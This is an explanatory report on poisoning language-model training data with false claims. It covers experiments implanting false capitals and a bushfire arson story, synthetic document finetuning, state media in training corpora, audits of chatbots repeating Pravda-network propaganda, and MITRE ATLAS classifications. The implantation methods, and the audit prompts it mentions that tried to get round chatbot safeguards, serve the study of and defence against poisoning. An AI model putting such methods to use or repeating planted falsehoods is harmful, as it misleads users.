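| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100.0 | 6.9 | 21.3 | 56.5 | 34.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100.0 | 1.6 | 5.6 | 88.7 | 85.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 97.2 | 1.8 | 4.9 | 91.4 | 87.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 96.4 | 2.4 | 6.8 | 84.7 | 79.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4 | 1.1 | 2.8 | 95.8 | 88.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.6 | 3.1 | 13.4 | 88.1 | 61.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6 | 0.3 | 2.7 | 99.4 | 96.1 |
| Kimi-Linear-48B | 95.8 | 2.6 | 6.4 | 84.2 | 78.9 |

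When asked directly, the models favoured the false capital 95.8% to 100% of the time, but they picked it in the game only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than in the controls. Even with a larger dose of 4,000 false statements per country, the six models tested picked the false capital in at most 19.6% of games.

Most of the gap comes from changing the type of question. The smallest Qwen model still chose the false capital 94.5% of the time when it picked from eight cities instead of two. On a single yes-or-no question that separated the true and false capitals, its answer favored the false one only 42.4% of the time, compared with 27% to 29% for truthfully trained models. Unlike the yes-or-no questions, the unfinished sentences closely resembled the training statements. Training had evidently changed how the model completed a familiar sentence much more than how it answered other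 questions about the same fact.

Answers to direct questions roughly follow the share of statements in the corpus that make the false claim. In the runs with the two smallest models, the corpus kept 465 true statements about each target country, so adding 1,000 false ones gave the false claim a 68% share. Adding 500 gave it a 52% share, and the models favoured the false capital on 54.5% of direct questions.

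### Errors that the direct question misses

At that lower dose, the poisoning affected picks in the game even for facts that seemed untouched when the models were asked directly. Under direct questioning, each of the two smallest models still favoured the true capital in 15 of 33 cases. Those 15 cases accounted for 26 of the 63 game picks that changed from the true capital to the false one in the 0.5-billion-parameter model, and for 12 of 18 in the 1.5-billion-parameter model. Two truthfully trained models differed in this way on only 3 and 1.5 boards on average.

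The direct test records only which city is more probable, so it can miss a large change. In the cases where the smaller model still passed, the true capital was about 100 million times as probable as the false one before poisoning, averaged per token, and only about 1.2 times as probable afterward.

Some of the errors also had no obvious connection to the planted claim. Gemma's correct picks fell by 26.4 points, while its false picks rose by only 10.3. If a model answers some questions as if the capital were Paris and others as if it were Berlin, its answers taken together may best match a third city, such as Rome. The smallest Qwen model fits this explanation, because it lost accuracy mainly on questions that separated the true and false capitals. A separate Gemma run at a lower dose got worse both at those questions and at ones that didn't separate the two capitals, so part of its loss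 was probably general damage to its ability to answer questions.

A planted claim is more likely to spread when the model writes it down before giving another answer. Tian and Rizoiu asked poisoned models about the currency of a country's capital. When asked for only the currency, one model correctly gave the Chilean peso for Chile. When asked to name the capital first, it wrote "Berlin" and then "Euro". Across 231 such questions to three poisoned models, the answer fitted the false city 63 times when the models named the capital first, and once when they gave only the final answer. Only four of the prompts passed the researchers' strictest checks, all for the same model, so the results show that such errors can happen but not how common they are. Chatbots often write out intermediate steps, though, and a false fact in any of those steps can affect the answer.

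### The bushfire story without its number

The capital experiment used artificial sentences. To test a real falsehood, Tian and Rizoiu used the Facebook posts about arson arrests during Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. They asked each model 12 questions calling for summaries, opinions or briefings about the fires. Ten of the questions did not mention arson.

Each kind of training was run three times, giving 36 answers in total. In 15 of their 36 answers, models trained on the false posts said that police had arrested people for arson, compared with one answer after neutral training and three after training on corrected posts. Thirteen of the 15 were answers to questions that did not mention arson. The models trained on false posts made the claim in seven of nine answers to requests for a public briefing. Across their three runs, the claim appeared in 2 to 8 of 12 answers, while no control run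 produced it more than once.

Only seven of the 15 answers repeated the figure of 183 arrests. Others gave 13, 18 or 133, so a search of the output for "183" would have missed more than half of the answers. To find out which part of the posts the story was learned from, the researchers wrote new passages that varied the number and the legal wording separately, then asked four new questions in each of three runs.

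| Number in the training text | Wording in the training text | Answers asserting arson arrests | Answers giving 183 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | Charged over alleged deliberately lit fires | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| 24 | Arrested for arson | 7 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| 183 | Charged over alleged deliberately lit fires | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 183 | Arrested for arson | 8 of 12 | 5 of 12 |

Models learned the arrest story from the wording alone, even when the number was correct. Those trained on "arrested for arson" never described the 24 people as charged, while those trained on the accurate wording did so at least half the time. But "24 people were arrested for arson" is a much milder error than the original posts, because someone charged over a deliberately lit fire may well have been arrested too. Most of the harm in the original claim came from inflating 24 alleged arsonists to more than 180.

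The number 183 appeared less often with further training, but its influence on decisions did not fade. Early in training, 22 of 48 replies about how many people were charged gave 183. By the end, only three did, mostly because the models had switched to 133. The researchers checked each reply against thresholds of 50 and 100, both above the true count of 24. Wrong results rose from 78 of 96 to 86 over the same period. Neutral training also ended with 68 wrong results, so most of these errors would probably have occurred without the posts. Training on corrected posts reduced wrong results to 48, although even those models never gave the correct count.

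### Implanting false facts with documents

Other researchers plant false facts as a tool for AI safety. A developer might want to replace a model's knowledge of a dangerous procedure with harmless nonsense. In *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025) start with a detailed description of a world in which the false claim is true. A language model uses this description to write thousands of news articles, textbook passages and other documents, and checks each one for consistency. The researchers then train the target model on these documents as if they were more pretraining text, usually about 40,000 for one claim.

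They say a model believes a claim if it acts as though the claim were true in a wide range of contexts. Their tests included multiple-choice questions, open questions and a harder test in which the model saw the true and false accounts side by side and had to choose the more likely one. The claims ranged from invented events to plain contradictions of science. One false claim was that 12 countries were bidding for the 2034 World Cup, when Saudi Arabia was the only bidder.

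Less plausible claims did worse in the side-by-side test. Claude 3.5 Haiku, trained on documents saying that gravity follows an inverse cube law, used that law to solve a physics problem. But when shown both laws and asked to choose, it correctly picked the inverse square law, so the training had not removed what it had learned earlier.

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested how far such facts spread. They implanted 24 false claims, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B, a much larger model than most of those in the capital game. One claim was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. They then asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial kitchen and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how quickly its ovens wear out.

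The implanted claims affected all three kinds of answer. The effect was weaker for the most obviously false claims, at least in practical tasks such as writing code, but some of these claims still affected answers on distantly related topics. For instance, the false law of gravity changed the model's estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.

### Challenging an implanted claim

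Slocum and colleagues told the trained models that their recent training contained something false and that they should reason from first principles, but this only slightly weakened most of the implanted claims. They also had a second model argue against each claim over four turns of conversation. The trained models usually kept to the claim and often defended it with details from the planted documents. The most implausible claims again held up worst.

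Longer reasoning made little difference either. In one test, Qwen3-32B, a model built to reason before it answers, could use up to about 1,200 tokens of reasoning. In one case its reasoning included the common advice to bake cakes at 350°F but still ended at 450°F. A model that reasons from a false premise can reach a false conclusion even if its logic is sound.

False claims in the prompt were much easier to correct. A persuasive prompt could make an ordinary model use a false fact in related tasks, but the model often dropped it when challenged. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) found a similar weakness even in models trained to accept facts from their prompts. This suggests that a user who pushes back is more likely to correct a claim in a chatbot's prompt than one in its weights.

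Slocum and colleagues also examined the models with probes, simple classifiers that predict from a model's internal state whether it represents a statement as true. Ordinary probes classified most implanted falsehoods as true. A stricter probe, trained on examples of implanted facts, recognised most of the falsehoods but missed all the invented events dated after the model's original training data ended and three of the five dated before. The most plausible false claims were therefore the hardest to distinguish from real knowledge.

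Tarnwick's invented recall is more like these events than like a new law of gravity. Companies do recall kettles, and nothing else a model has learned would make a recall in 2021 seem impossible. If a model learned the claim, it could affect a buying guide, a safety checklist for landlords or an estimate of the company's legal costs, even if nobody asked about recalls.

### Why did some claims spread further?

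Differences in the planted text probably explain much of the gap between the two sets of results. Tian and Rizoiu trained their models on short sentences built from a few templates. Slocum and colleagues used documents that described the false fact in many settings, along with reasons for it and its consequences. When they instead trained a model on paraphrases of one description, the fact spread less, and they consider the variety of documents a main cause of the wider spread. Some of the indirect answers may also have been closer to recall than to reasoning, since the planted documents could have discussed those same consequences.

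Plausibility matters too, because a false capital of France contradicts far more existing text than an invented recent event does. The tests also differed. Slocum and colleagues excluded ambiguous answers, which makes the effect look larger, and mostly compared their models with the original model rather than a matched control.

An effect can also weaken gradually with distance from the training topic. In *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, models fine-tuned on liberal or conservative conversations showed a smaller political shift on questions further from the training data, but the shift still affected their results on a separate test of gender bias.

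An attacker would struggle to match the conditions in the document experiments. Graf and colleagues estimated that a web comment has a 0.13% chance of being included in a corpus. At that rate, an attacker would have to try to post comments on about 31 million pages to get 40,000 documents included.

The capital and bushfire results come from a preprint. Seven of the eight models in the game had at most 9 billion parameters, and the eighth uses only about 3 billion of its 48 billion at a time. False statements made up about 35% of the training text in the runs with the two smallest models, far more than any web attacker could achieve. The bushfire study covers one family of claims and one small model, with three runs per condition. The preprint's main text calls this model Qwen3.5, but the appendix calls it Qwen2.5-1.5B.

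### Training on the truth

More training on unrelated text did not remove the false capitals. After 2,048 steps on text that left out the target countries, 146 of 165 prompts produced a false capital, up from 121 before. Wang and colleagues likewise found that fine-tuning on mathematics did not weaken implanted facts. But planted brand preferences lost most of their strength in post-training, so a developer can't count on later training to remove a claim or to leave it in place.

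Training on true statements worked much better for direct questions than for the game. In one experiment, Tian and Rizoiu replaced every true statement about the target countries with a false one, then trained the poisoned models on the true statements. The models again preferred the true capital in 96.4% to 100% of direct comparisons. In the game, however, they picked it only 10.8% of the time, slightly less often than random guessing. Models that had never been poisoned but were given the same corrective training picked it 88.4% of the time.

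The corrected models rarely repeated the falsehoods, picking the planted capital on only 25 of 825 boards. But their yes-or-no answers barely depended on which answer was correct. They answered "true" to 50.1% of the questions for which that was correct and to 49.0% of those for which it was wrong. Before the correction, the same models had picked the true capital in 81.1% to 93.5% of games, despite the false training. Correcting the poisoned models had damaged their ability to answer this type of question. The same amount of unrelated training did less damage, and the experiment doesn't show why.

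The damage was much smaller when the false statements had been added beside the true ones. Correction brought the direct preference for the true capital to 98.8% in both poisoned and clean models. The poisoned models' accuracy in the game fell only from 88.8% to 82.7%, and they ended up better than the corrected clean models in some runs and worse in others. Adding false statements is closer to most poisoning through the web, where an attacker can't delete what others have written, while replacing the true statements is closer to someone rewriting the only few pages about an obscure company.

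The evidence for the severe loss after replacement is also very limited, coming from three runs with one model. The researchers screened nine combinations of model and subject, but six did not play the game well enough to include. Of the other three, only the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on capitals had clean versions that could still play properly after further training.

A correction may last through further training. In single runs with Llama and Gemma, the researchers corrected the models, then trained them on more text that didn't mention the target countries. Neither model gave a false capital in any of 48 later tests.

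Correct information in the prompt can also help, without changing the weights. When the prompt explained the difference between the legal categories, none of 12 answers from the models trained on the false bushfire posts mentioned arson arrests, though three still gave a wrong number of charges. For the most implausible facts that Wang and colleagues implanted, a prompt describing the truth reversed the models' multiple-choice answers but had less effect on their answers to open questions.

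### What can one question show?

A language model has no single record of a fact that a tester can look up, so two questions about the same fact can get incompatible answers. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?*, a partial replication of work by Wang and colleagues, describes a model as having a collection of belief-like tendencies instead of clear beliefs. Tian and Rizoiu trained a small Qwen model on false capitals for 12 countries. It gave the false capital for 11 of them when asked for a city, but gave all 12 correctly when asked for a sentence. Llama gave six false answers when asked for a city and 11 when asked for a sentence.

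The results also depend on how answers are scored. The first count for Llama accepted only a bare city name and found one false answer to the city question. Counting full sentences as well raised the total to six. Comparing the probabilities of the true and false capitals can also mislead. Llama wrote 17 false statements in one set of tests, ten of them when the true capital had scored higher. No model in those tests wrote the truth when the false capital had scored higher, so a higher score for the false capital was more informative than a higher score for the true one.

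Suppose a chatbot with search switched off says that Tarnwick recalled its kettles. That answer doesn't show whether the claim also affects the chatbot's buying advice, and a correct answer wouldn't rule out such an effect. A better test would ask about recalls in several ways, then request a product comparison and a safety briefing without mentioning recalls. But a tester of a commercial chatbot still has no matched model trained without the claim to compare it with. In the bushfire study, neutral training also produced many wrong numbers, and without those control runs, researchers would have attributed all of the errors to the posts.

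## Has this happened to deployed chatbots?

State-controlled media has probably influenced what deployed chatbots say about some governments, but as a by-product of press control rather than a deliberate attempt to poison a model. Evidence of successful deliberate poisoning is much weaker. The best-known suspect is the pro-Kremlin Pravda network, whose pages chatbots have repeatedly cited. The chatbots probably found most of those pages through live search, and the main audits of the network can't show whether its articles have changed any model's weights.

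### Telling training from retrieval

Suppose a chatbot says that Tarnwick recalled its kettles in 2021. Four tests can help tell whether the claim came from the model's weights or from a web page the chatbot had just found.

The simplest way to check whether a false claim came from web search is to switch search off and ask again. If the answer still mentions Tarnwick's kettle recall, it came from the model's weights, but the model didn't necessarily learn it from planted text. A question such as "Why did Tarnwick recall its kettles?" already contains the claim, and a model may make up a reason. A tester should ask neutrally, and also ask about a company nobody has lied about, to see how often the model invents recalls.

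Another test is to enter the first half of an unusual sentence from the suspected source. A model that completes it almost word for word has very likely trained on that sentence or a copy of it. This is evidence that the text was in the corpus, but not that it changed the model's answers, because a model can recite a press release and still answer questions about its subject correctly. A model that fails the test may still have trained on the sentence, since models can recite only a small part of their training data.

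Testers can look for a source's influence on a chatbot by asking the same question in two languages. If the source publishes mostly in one language, its effect should be strongest in that language. Both answers come from the same model, so testers don't need an unpoisoned copy. But text in two languages differs in many ways, so they also need to ask questions on unrelated topics as a control.

Dates can sometimes rule out training as the source of a claim, because a model can't have learned a claim that first appeared after its training cutoff, the date of the latest text in its training data. In *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) audited ten chatbots for NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. One chatbot cited a Pravda article dated February 20, 2025, and NewsGuard published the audit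 on March 6. Two weeks is too short to collect data, train a model and release it, so the chatbot almost certainly found the article through search. An older claim could have come from either training or search, and dates can't show which.

### Chinese state media in training data

*State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, Nature, May 2026) reports six connected studies. Four trace Chinese state media from open training data to the answers of commercial models, one tests whether the models have memorized it, and the last compares 37 other countries.

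In the first study, the researchers looked for state-coordinated text in CulturaX, an open multilingual corpus derived from Common Crawl, by comparing its Chinese documents with state-scripted news articles and articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, a Communist Party study app. They found substantial overlap in five-word sequences in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese part of the corpus. That is about 41 times the rate for documents from Chinese Wikipedia.

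The overall rate understates how much this text could affect answers about politics. Waight and colleagues report that up to 24% of documents mentioning political leaders or institutions matched. (UC San Diego's press release about the research, *Governments May Shape What AI Chatbots Say*, gives 23%.) A match doesn't prove that a document supports the government, because a critical document that quotes an official article at length could also match.

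Only about 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news domains. Most of the rest were presumably copied or reworked versions on other sites. A developer that blocked every known state outlet would still keep nearly nine in ten of the matching documents.

These figures describe an open corpus, and commercial developers may have filtered theirs differently. The second study therefore tested whether commercial models could complete phrases from state media. *Memorization Evidence*, a page on the project's website, explains the method. The researchers used a statistical procedure to select 1,000 phrases typical of state-coordinated media and 1,000 typical of ordinary Chinese web text. They gave each model the first half of a phrase and compared its continuation with the real ending. They counted the phrase as memorised if the number of character changes needed to turn the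 continuation into the real ending was less than 40% of the length.

The original five models, all from OpenAI or Anthropic, completed 3–10% of the state-media phrases, a rate at least as high as their rate for ordinary web phrases. The threshold is fairly loose, and official slogans are formulaic, so some completions may have been good guesses. But the result suggests that developers hadn't removed this material from the models' training data.

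Newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, completed more of the phrases. Part of the increase may come from changes to the test. The newer models were told to continue the text without commenting on it, and their replies could be four times as long. The revised scoring counts the ending anywhere in a reply, so a longer reply has more chances to match.

### Does state media change a model's answers?

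The third study tested this directly by continuing to pretrain copies of Llama-2-13b, an open model with 13 billion parameters. Each copy was trained on one kind of Chinese text: scripted news, other state-controlled news, or general web text from CulturaX. The researchers then asked the models about Chinese leaders, institutions and politics, and compared each answer with the original model's.

After training on 6,400 scripted documents, the model gave the more pro-government answer in nearly 80% of comparisons when questioned in Chinese. A rate of 50% would mean no difference. This measure doesn't show how much more favourable the answers were, but some changes were large. Waight and colleagues describe one in Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model said it was. After training on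 state-coordinated documents, the model said China was a democratic country.

The 80% figure overstates the effect of the scripting itself, because *How state coordinated media exposure during pretraining shapes model responses*, another of the project's pages, shows that all three kinds of text made the answers more favourable. The stronger evidence is that scripted news had the largest effect, followed by other state media and then general web text, which serves as an approximate matched control. The training also affected answers in other languages, especially those with similar writing systems, such as Japanese.

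The researchers in this experiment changed the model themselves. They caution that recently added documents influence a model more, so the same 6,400 documents scattered through a commercial corpus would probably have had a much smaller effect.

In the fourth and fifth studies, researchers asked commercial models the same questions in Chinese and English. Nine annotators compared pairs of answers from GPT-3.5 without knowing which language had been used to prompt each one. They judged the Chinese-prompted answer more favourable to China 75.3% of the time. For questions that were not about China, the rate was no different from chance, so it is unlikely that the model was simply more positive in Chinese about everything. Tests with other commercial models and with real users' questions showed the same tendency.

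Training data are a plausible explanation, but the comparison can't separate the effect of scripted articles from that of other Chinese text. Censorship also raises the share of favourable text by removing criticism. Developers may have done less post-training in Chinese than in English, which would leave more of what the model learned in pretraining intact.

### The comparison of 37 countries

For the sixth study, Waight and colleagues chose countries that are home to at least 70% of the speakers of their national language. In such countries, a government's control of its press should affect much of what appears in the language. Spanish-speaking countries would be poor choices because no single government controls most Spanish-language media.

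*Cross-National Audit* describes the method. Researchers asked each model about 135 politically sensitive questions per country, in English and in the national language. They translated the answers so that another language model could compare them in both languages, and randomised the order of the answers. They compared the results with each country's score on the World Press Freedom Index. The less free a country's press, the more often the answer in the national language was more favourable than the English one. For countries with a free press, there was little difference between the two languages.

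This is a correlation, as the researchers acknowledge. Countries with little press freedom may also differ in how much text their languages have online, how well models handle those languages, and how people there write about politics. The China studies support one explanation, but nobody has repeated the full chain of evidence for all 37 countries.

The models in the Nature article are now old, so the team reran the tests on current ones. The pattern remained when they compared 38 countries using GPT-5.5. The newer analysis leaves out questions that a model refused to answer, which excludes 33.6% of the questions for DeepSeek V4 Pro but only 2.5% for GPT-5.5.

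Waight and colleagues found the same kind of shift that poisoning would cause, but they do not claim that anyone deliberately manipulated the models. Margaret Roberts, a co-author, says in UC San Diego's release that the results don't show that AI companies are trying to please these governments, or that governments control their media in order to influence chatbots. The researchers expect governments to try to influence chatbots in future, if they aren't trying already.

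### State media from other countries

In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) searched FineWeb and its multilingual counterpart, FineWeb-2, and found 118 million articles in 114 languages from state media outlets. The total includes articles from editorially independent public broadcasters such as the BBC, so most of their analysis separates these from articles by government-controlled outlets.

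In English web crawls, government-controlled outlets supplied 39% of state-media pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025. State media as a whole fell from 0.36% to 0.19% of all pages over that period, so the controlled outlets' share of all pages rose only from roughly 0.14% to 0.18%. Much of the recent change came from independent publishers blocking crawlers. A government's account of a disputed subject can therefore make up a larger share of the claims because other publishers have blocked crawlers from theirs.

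State media is far more prominent in some less widely used languages. It supplies 17.8% of the Uyghur pages in FineWeb-2 and 7.8% of the Belarusian ones. About 59% of the Uyghur state-media pages come from state-controlled outlets. These outlets are not necessarily Chinese, because since 2025 the classification that Li and colleagues used has also counted the US agency that funds Voice of America and Radio Free Asia as state-controlled.

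This evidence shows that the text is in a corpus, but not that it changed a model. Li and colleagues tested the articles' influence by giving a model a country's state media as search results, not by training it on them. The model's answers about territorial disputes moved towards that country's claims. English-language articles, which mostly address foreign readers, had the strongest effect.

### The Pravda network

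The Pravda network may publish partly for machines to read, unlike ordinary state media. It began in April 2022, and the French government agency Viginum identified it in February 2024. According to Viginum, a web company in Russian-occupied Crimea runs it. The sites mostly republish material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin commentators, translated into dozens of languages.

The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit that studies disinformation, estimated in 2025 that the network published at least 3 million articles a year. Its more specific figure of 3.6 million is based on a sample in which the sites published about 20,000 articles every 48 hours. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots* counts 182 domains and subdomains targeting at least 74 countries and regions.

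The American Sunlight Project calls the suspected strategy "LLM grooming", meaning the mass production of false narratives online to influence what language models say. Its main evidence is that hardly anyone reads the sites. The network's Telegram channels averaged 43 followers, and its X accounts averaged 23. One English-language site had about 955 visitors a month, compared with an estimated 14.4 million for the site of the Russian state broadcaster RT. The nonprofit also found the pages so awkward to use that they seemed unlikely to be meant for human readers.

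At a Moscow conference in January 2025, John Mark Dougan, an American who produces pro-Russian propaganda, said that by spreading Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". The network has repeated some of Dougan's false stories, but his speech doesn't establish what its operators intend. They could also be trying to rank well in ordinary search results, which would equally explain how much the network publishes and its search-engine techniques, or they may want to impress whoever pays them. There is reasonable evidence that the operators are targeting machines, but it doesn't show whether they are aiming at search engines, training data or both.

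### How often do chatbots repeat its claims?

Sadeghi and Blachez tested 15 false claims that the network had spread. They asked about each in three ways: as a neutral question, as a leading question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request from someone trying to produce misinformation. According to the 2025 repost of their full report in the AI Incident Database, 33.55% of the 450 replies repeated the false claim, 48.22% debunked it and 18.22% did neither.

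Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found a much lower rate. On April 22, 2025, they asked four chatbots 13 yes-or-no questions, repeating each question to each chatbot in four separate sessions in Britain and four in Switzerland.

| | Sadeghi and Blachez | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Questions | 15 claims, three prompts each | 13 yes-or-no questions |
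| Replies | 450 | 416 |
| Replies that repeated or supported a false claim | 34% | 5% |
| Replies that linked to Pravda pages | 12% | 8% |

The two audits are fairly close on how often chatbots cited the network. They differ mainly on how often the chatbots endorsed a false claim, and the prompts probably explain much of that difference. A third of the NewsGuard prompts (150) were written as if by a bad actor, and some of these included instructions for getting round the chatbots' safeguards. The chatbots repeated a false claim 151 times, so almost all of those failures could have come from these prompts.

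However, chatbots also gave false answers to simple questions. Four of the ten said yes when asked whether fighters from Ukraine's Azov battalion had burned an effigy of Donald Trump. Six accepted the false premise of "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", although Trump's social network had never been available in Ukraine. The results aren't separated by prompt style, so they don't show how often an ordinary user would have received a false answer.

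Alyukov and colleagues criticize NewsGuard's scoring for failing to distinguish chatbots that repeated a claim from those that flagged it as disinformation. This is only partly fair. The published scoring rules have a separate category for debunking, but a reply that repeated a claim and merely urged caution counted as misinformation. The second audit reused five of the claims NewsGuard had tested, about seven weeks after NewsGuard published its report. By then, chatbots could have found that report and other debunkings through search.

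### Manipulation or gaps in coverage?

Alyukov and colleagues argue that chatbots cite Pravda pages because of data voids, subjects on which reliable sources have published little. All 34 replies that cited the network answered narrow questions, such as whether the Pentagon supervises 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia. None answered the three questions on widely debunked claims, such as whether NATO forces are fighting in Ukraine. They reason that if grooming had worked, the citations should have appeared across all kinds of questions.

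That inference is weak, because successful grooming should also work best on thinly covered subjects. The claim-share formula predicts this for training data. Search works similarly, because a chatbot looking for sources on a story that only one site covers is likely to find that site. A data void explains why a planted page succeeds, but not why someone wrote it. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that a campaign could aim at such gaps, but they doubt that Pravda does, because it republishes pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media have covered the same story.

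The results for individual chatbots complicate both explanations. Copilot gave 28 of the 34 replies that cited a Pravda page. Gemini 2.5 Flash never cited one, yet it gave about 14 of the 21 replies that supported a false claim. Most of the false answers therefore had no visible link to the network. Gemini may have used other websites, drawn on its training or guessed, and the audit doesn't show which.

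Only four of the 34 replies that cited Pravda links used them to support a false claim. Of the other 30, about two-thirds warned that the claim was unverified or connected it to known disinformation. The rest presented the network's articles as one side of "conflicting reports", which gives a fabricated story more credibility than it deserves.

Both audits tested chatbots with web search, and neither repeated the questions with search switched off. They provide evidence that the chatbots cited web pages, but not that the models had changed. The disagreement over data voids is therefore mostly about retrieval.

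### Has Pravda text reached training data?

Some pages from the English-language Pravda site have reached Common Crawl, an archive that many developers use. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), reports that the archive held 37 pages from the site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. The site provides a sitemap, a list of its pages that helps crawlers find them.

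A single Common Crawl release contains roughly 2 billion pages, so 40,000 pages would be about 0.002% of it. Many would also be removed before the corpus was finished. If they survived at the average rate for Dolma 3, about one in 80, only 500 would remain. Copies of the same article would probably survive at a lower rate because of deduplication. Even so, a few dozen surviving articles could make up most of the text on an obscure allegation that no other publisher has examined.

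DFRLab tested for memorised text with the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model. Its training data end in December 2023, before most Pravda articles existed, so the test couldn't show whether a model had learned from them. Other propaganda provided a partial substitute:

- Given the opening of a January 2023 RT article about supposed US biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine, the model reproduced the rest almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times in 2023.
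- The model did not reproduce text from a site run by Doppelgänger, another Russian influence operation, although Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of its pages.
- Common Crawl had captured many pages from Glassbridge, a group of Chinese public relations firms that distribute state media. The pages DFRLab checked were empty, because they loaded their articles with scripts that the crawler doesn't run.
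- Press releases on Glassbridge sites didn't need those scripts. The model reproduced one from a Chinese state broadcaster almost word for word, though it may have learned the text from PR Newswire, which also distributed it.

The RT result is good evidence that a deployed model was trained on a piece of propaganda. But a base model that continues an RT article in RT's words may answer a question about the laboratories differently. Neither the RT test nor the Glassbridge test shows that training on such text changed a model's answers.

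DFRLab goes further and says that the Pravda material will "almost certainly skew" future models on subjects of interest to Russia. It cites the 250-document experiment, but the documents in that experiment trained models to produce gibberish in response to a trigger phrase. They did not plant claims about a topic.

The network's claims may also reach models through Wikipedia, which developers commonly use as training data. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found 1,907 links to Pravda sites on 1,672 Wikipedia pages in 44 languages, mostly Russian and Ukrainian. An editor who relies on one of these sites can repeat its claims in an article. The count doesn't show how many of the linked statements were false, or whether any of them reached a model.

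### The estimate of 500,000 replies a month

American Sunlight Project's *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?* estimates that people in the European Union receive at least 504,060 "Russian-influenced" chatbot replies about Ukraine each month. Nobody counted these replies. The estimate multiplies four figures:

**news visits × share about Ukraine × prompts per visit × share of replies influenced by Russia**

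To estimate news visits, the researchers multiplied each country's population by the percentage of people there who use chatbots for news, taken from a 2025 Reuters survey. This assumes that each user visits once a month, which is probably far too low. It also assumes that children use chatbots for news as often as adults do.

The share about Ukraine comes from Google Trends, which reports how popular a search topic is relative to others. If the researchers' comparison leaves out much of what people search for, Ukraine's share comes out too high. People may also ask chatbots different things from what they type into Google. The number of prompts per visit is an average over all subjects, and conversations about the war could be longer or shorter.

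The last figure, roughly 18%, comes from tests by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation. The American Sunlight Project first describes it as the rate of Russian-influenced replies and later as Russia's share of the sources that chatbots cite. The institute probably published the figure in *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), which examined when chatbots surface Russian state media. A reply can cite state media to report Moscow's claims or to refute them.

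The total depends heavily on this last step. Dividing 504,060 by 18% gives about 2.8 million replies on Ukraine a month. If 8% of them cited the Pravda network, as in the audit by Alyukov and colleagues, the total would be about 224,000. If 1% used the network's pages to support a false claim, it would be about 28,000. These rates measure narrower things and come from questions built around disinformation, so they aren't better estimates of the same quantity.

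The American Sunlight Project calls its total a conservative baseline, mainly because people probably visit more than once a month. But its other assumptions could make the total too high, so it isn't a reliable minimum. It is best read as a rough guess at how often chatbots cite Russian sources in replies about Ukraine, and it doesn't show whether those sources have changed a model. Alyukov and colleagues suggest that AI companies publish aggregated data on how people use their chatbots, which would replace the guesses about visits, topics and prompts with measurements.

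## How do MITRE ATLAS and other taxonomies classify it?

The Training Data Poisoning entry in MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, now covers false claims planted without a trigger. An earlier version described only backdoors. ATLAS still fits this kind of poisoning only loosely, because it mostly describes attackers who break into or tamper with something, and a person can post false articles on the open web without doing either.

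### How ATLAS is organised

MITRE, a US nonprofit research organisation, also runs ATT&CK, a similar catalogue for attacks on ordinary computer networks. Both catalogues give security teams a shared vocabulary for reporting incidents and planning tests. MITRE (2026) has supported work on simulated attacks for defenders to practise on. The first scenarios included prompt injection against organisations' chatbots. Training-data poisoning is harder to simulate because someone has to train a model.

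ATLAS splits an attack into tactics and techniques. A tactic is the attacker's goal at one stage, such as Initial Access (getting into the target system). A technique is a way of achieving that goal, and some techniques have narrower sub-techniques. Each has a code, such as AML.T0018.000 for Poison AI Model, a sub-technique of Manipulate AI Model (AML.T0018). The July 2026 release contains 16 tactics and about 100 techniques, up from 15 and 66 in September 2025, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2025).

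The September 2025 release of ATLAS introduced maturity ratings, which reflect the evidence behind a technique's use. A feasible technique has worked in research, a demonstrated one has worked in an exercise on a realistic system, and a realized one has appeared in a real attack. The rating doesn't show how often a technique succeeds. ATLAS also lists mitigations and case studies, and labels each case study as an exercise or an incident.

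### The entries on poisoned data

Five entries in the July 2026 release bear directly on poisoned training data.

| Entry | What the attacker does | Tactic that fits | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training Data Poisoning (T0020) | Adds, removes or changes training data, labels or feedback | Resource Development, Persistence | Realized |
| Publish Poisoned AI Artifacts: Datasets (T0115.000) | Publishes a poisoned dataset for others to train on | Resource Development | Demonstrated |
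| AI Supply Chain Compromise: Data (T0010.002) | Compromises data or labels that a developer gets from elsewhere | Initial Access | Realized |
| Poison AI Model (T0018.000) | Changes a model's weights, directly or through training | AI Attack Staging, Persistence | Demonstrated |
| Erode Dataset Integrity (T0059) | Spoils a dataset so that people trust it less or waste effort repairing it | Impact | Demonstrated |

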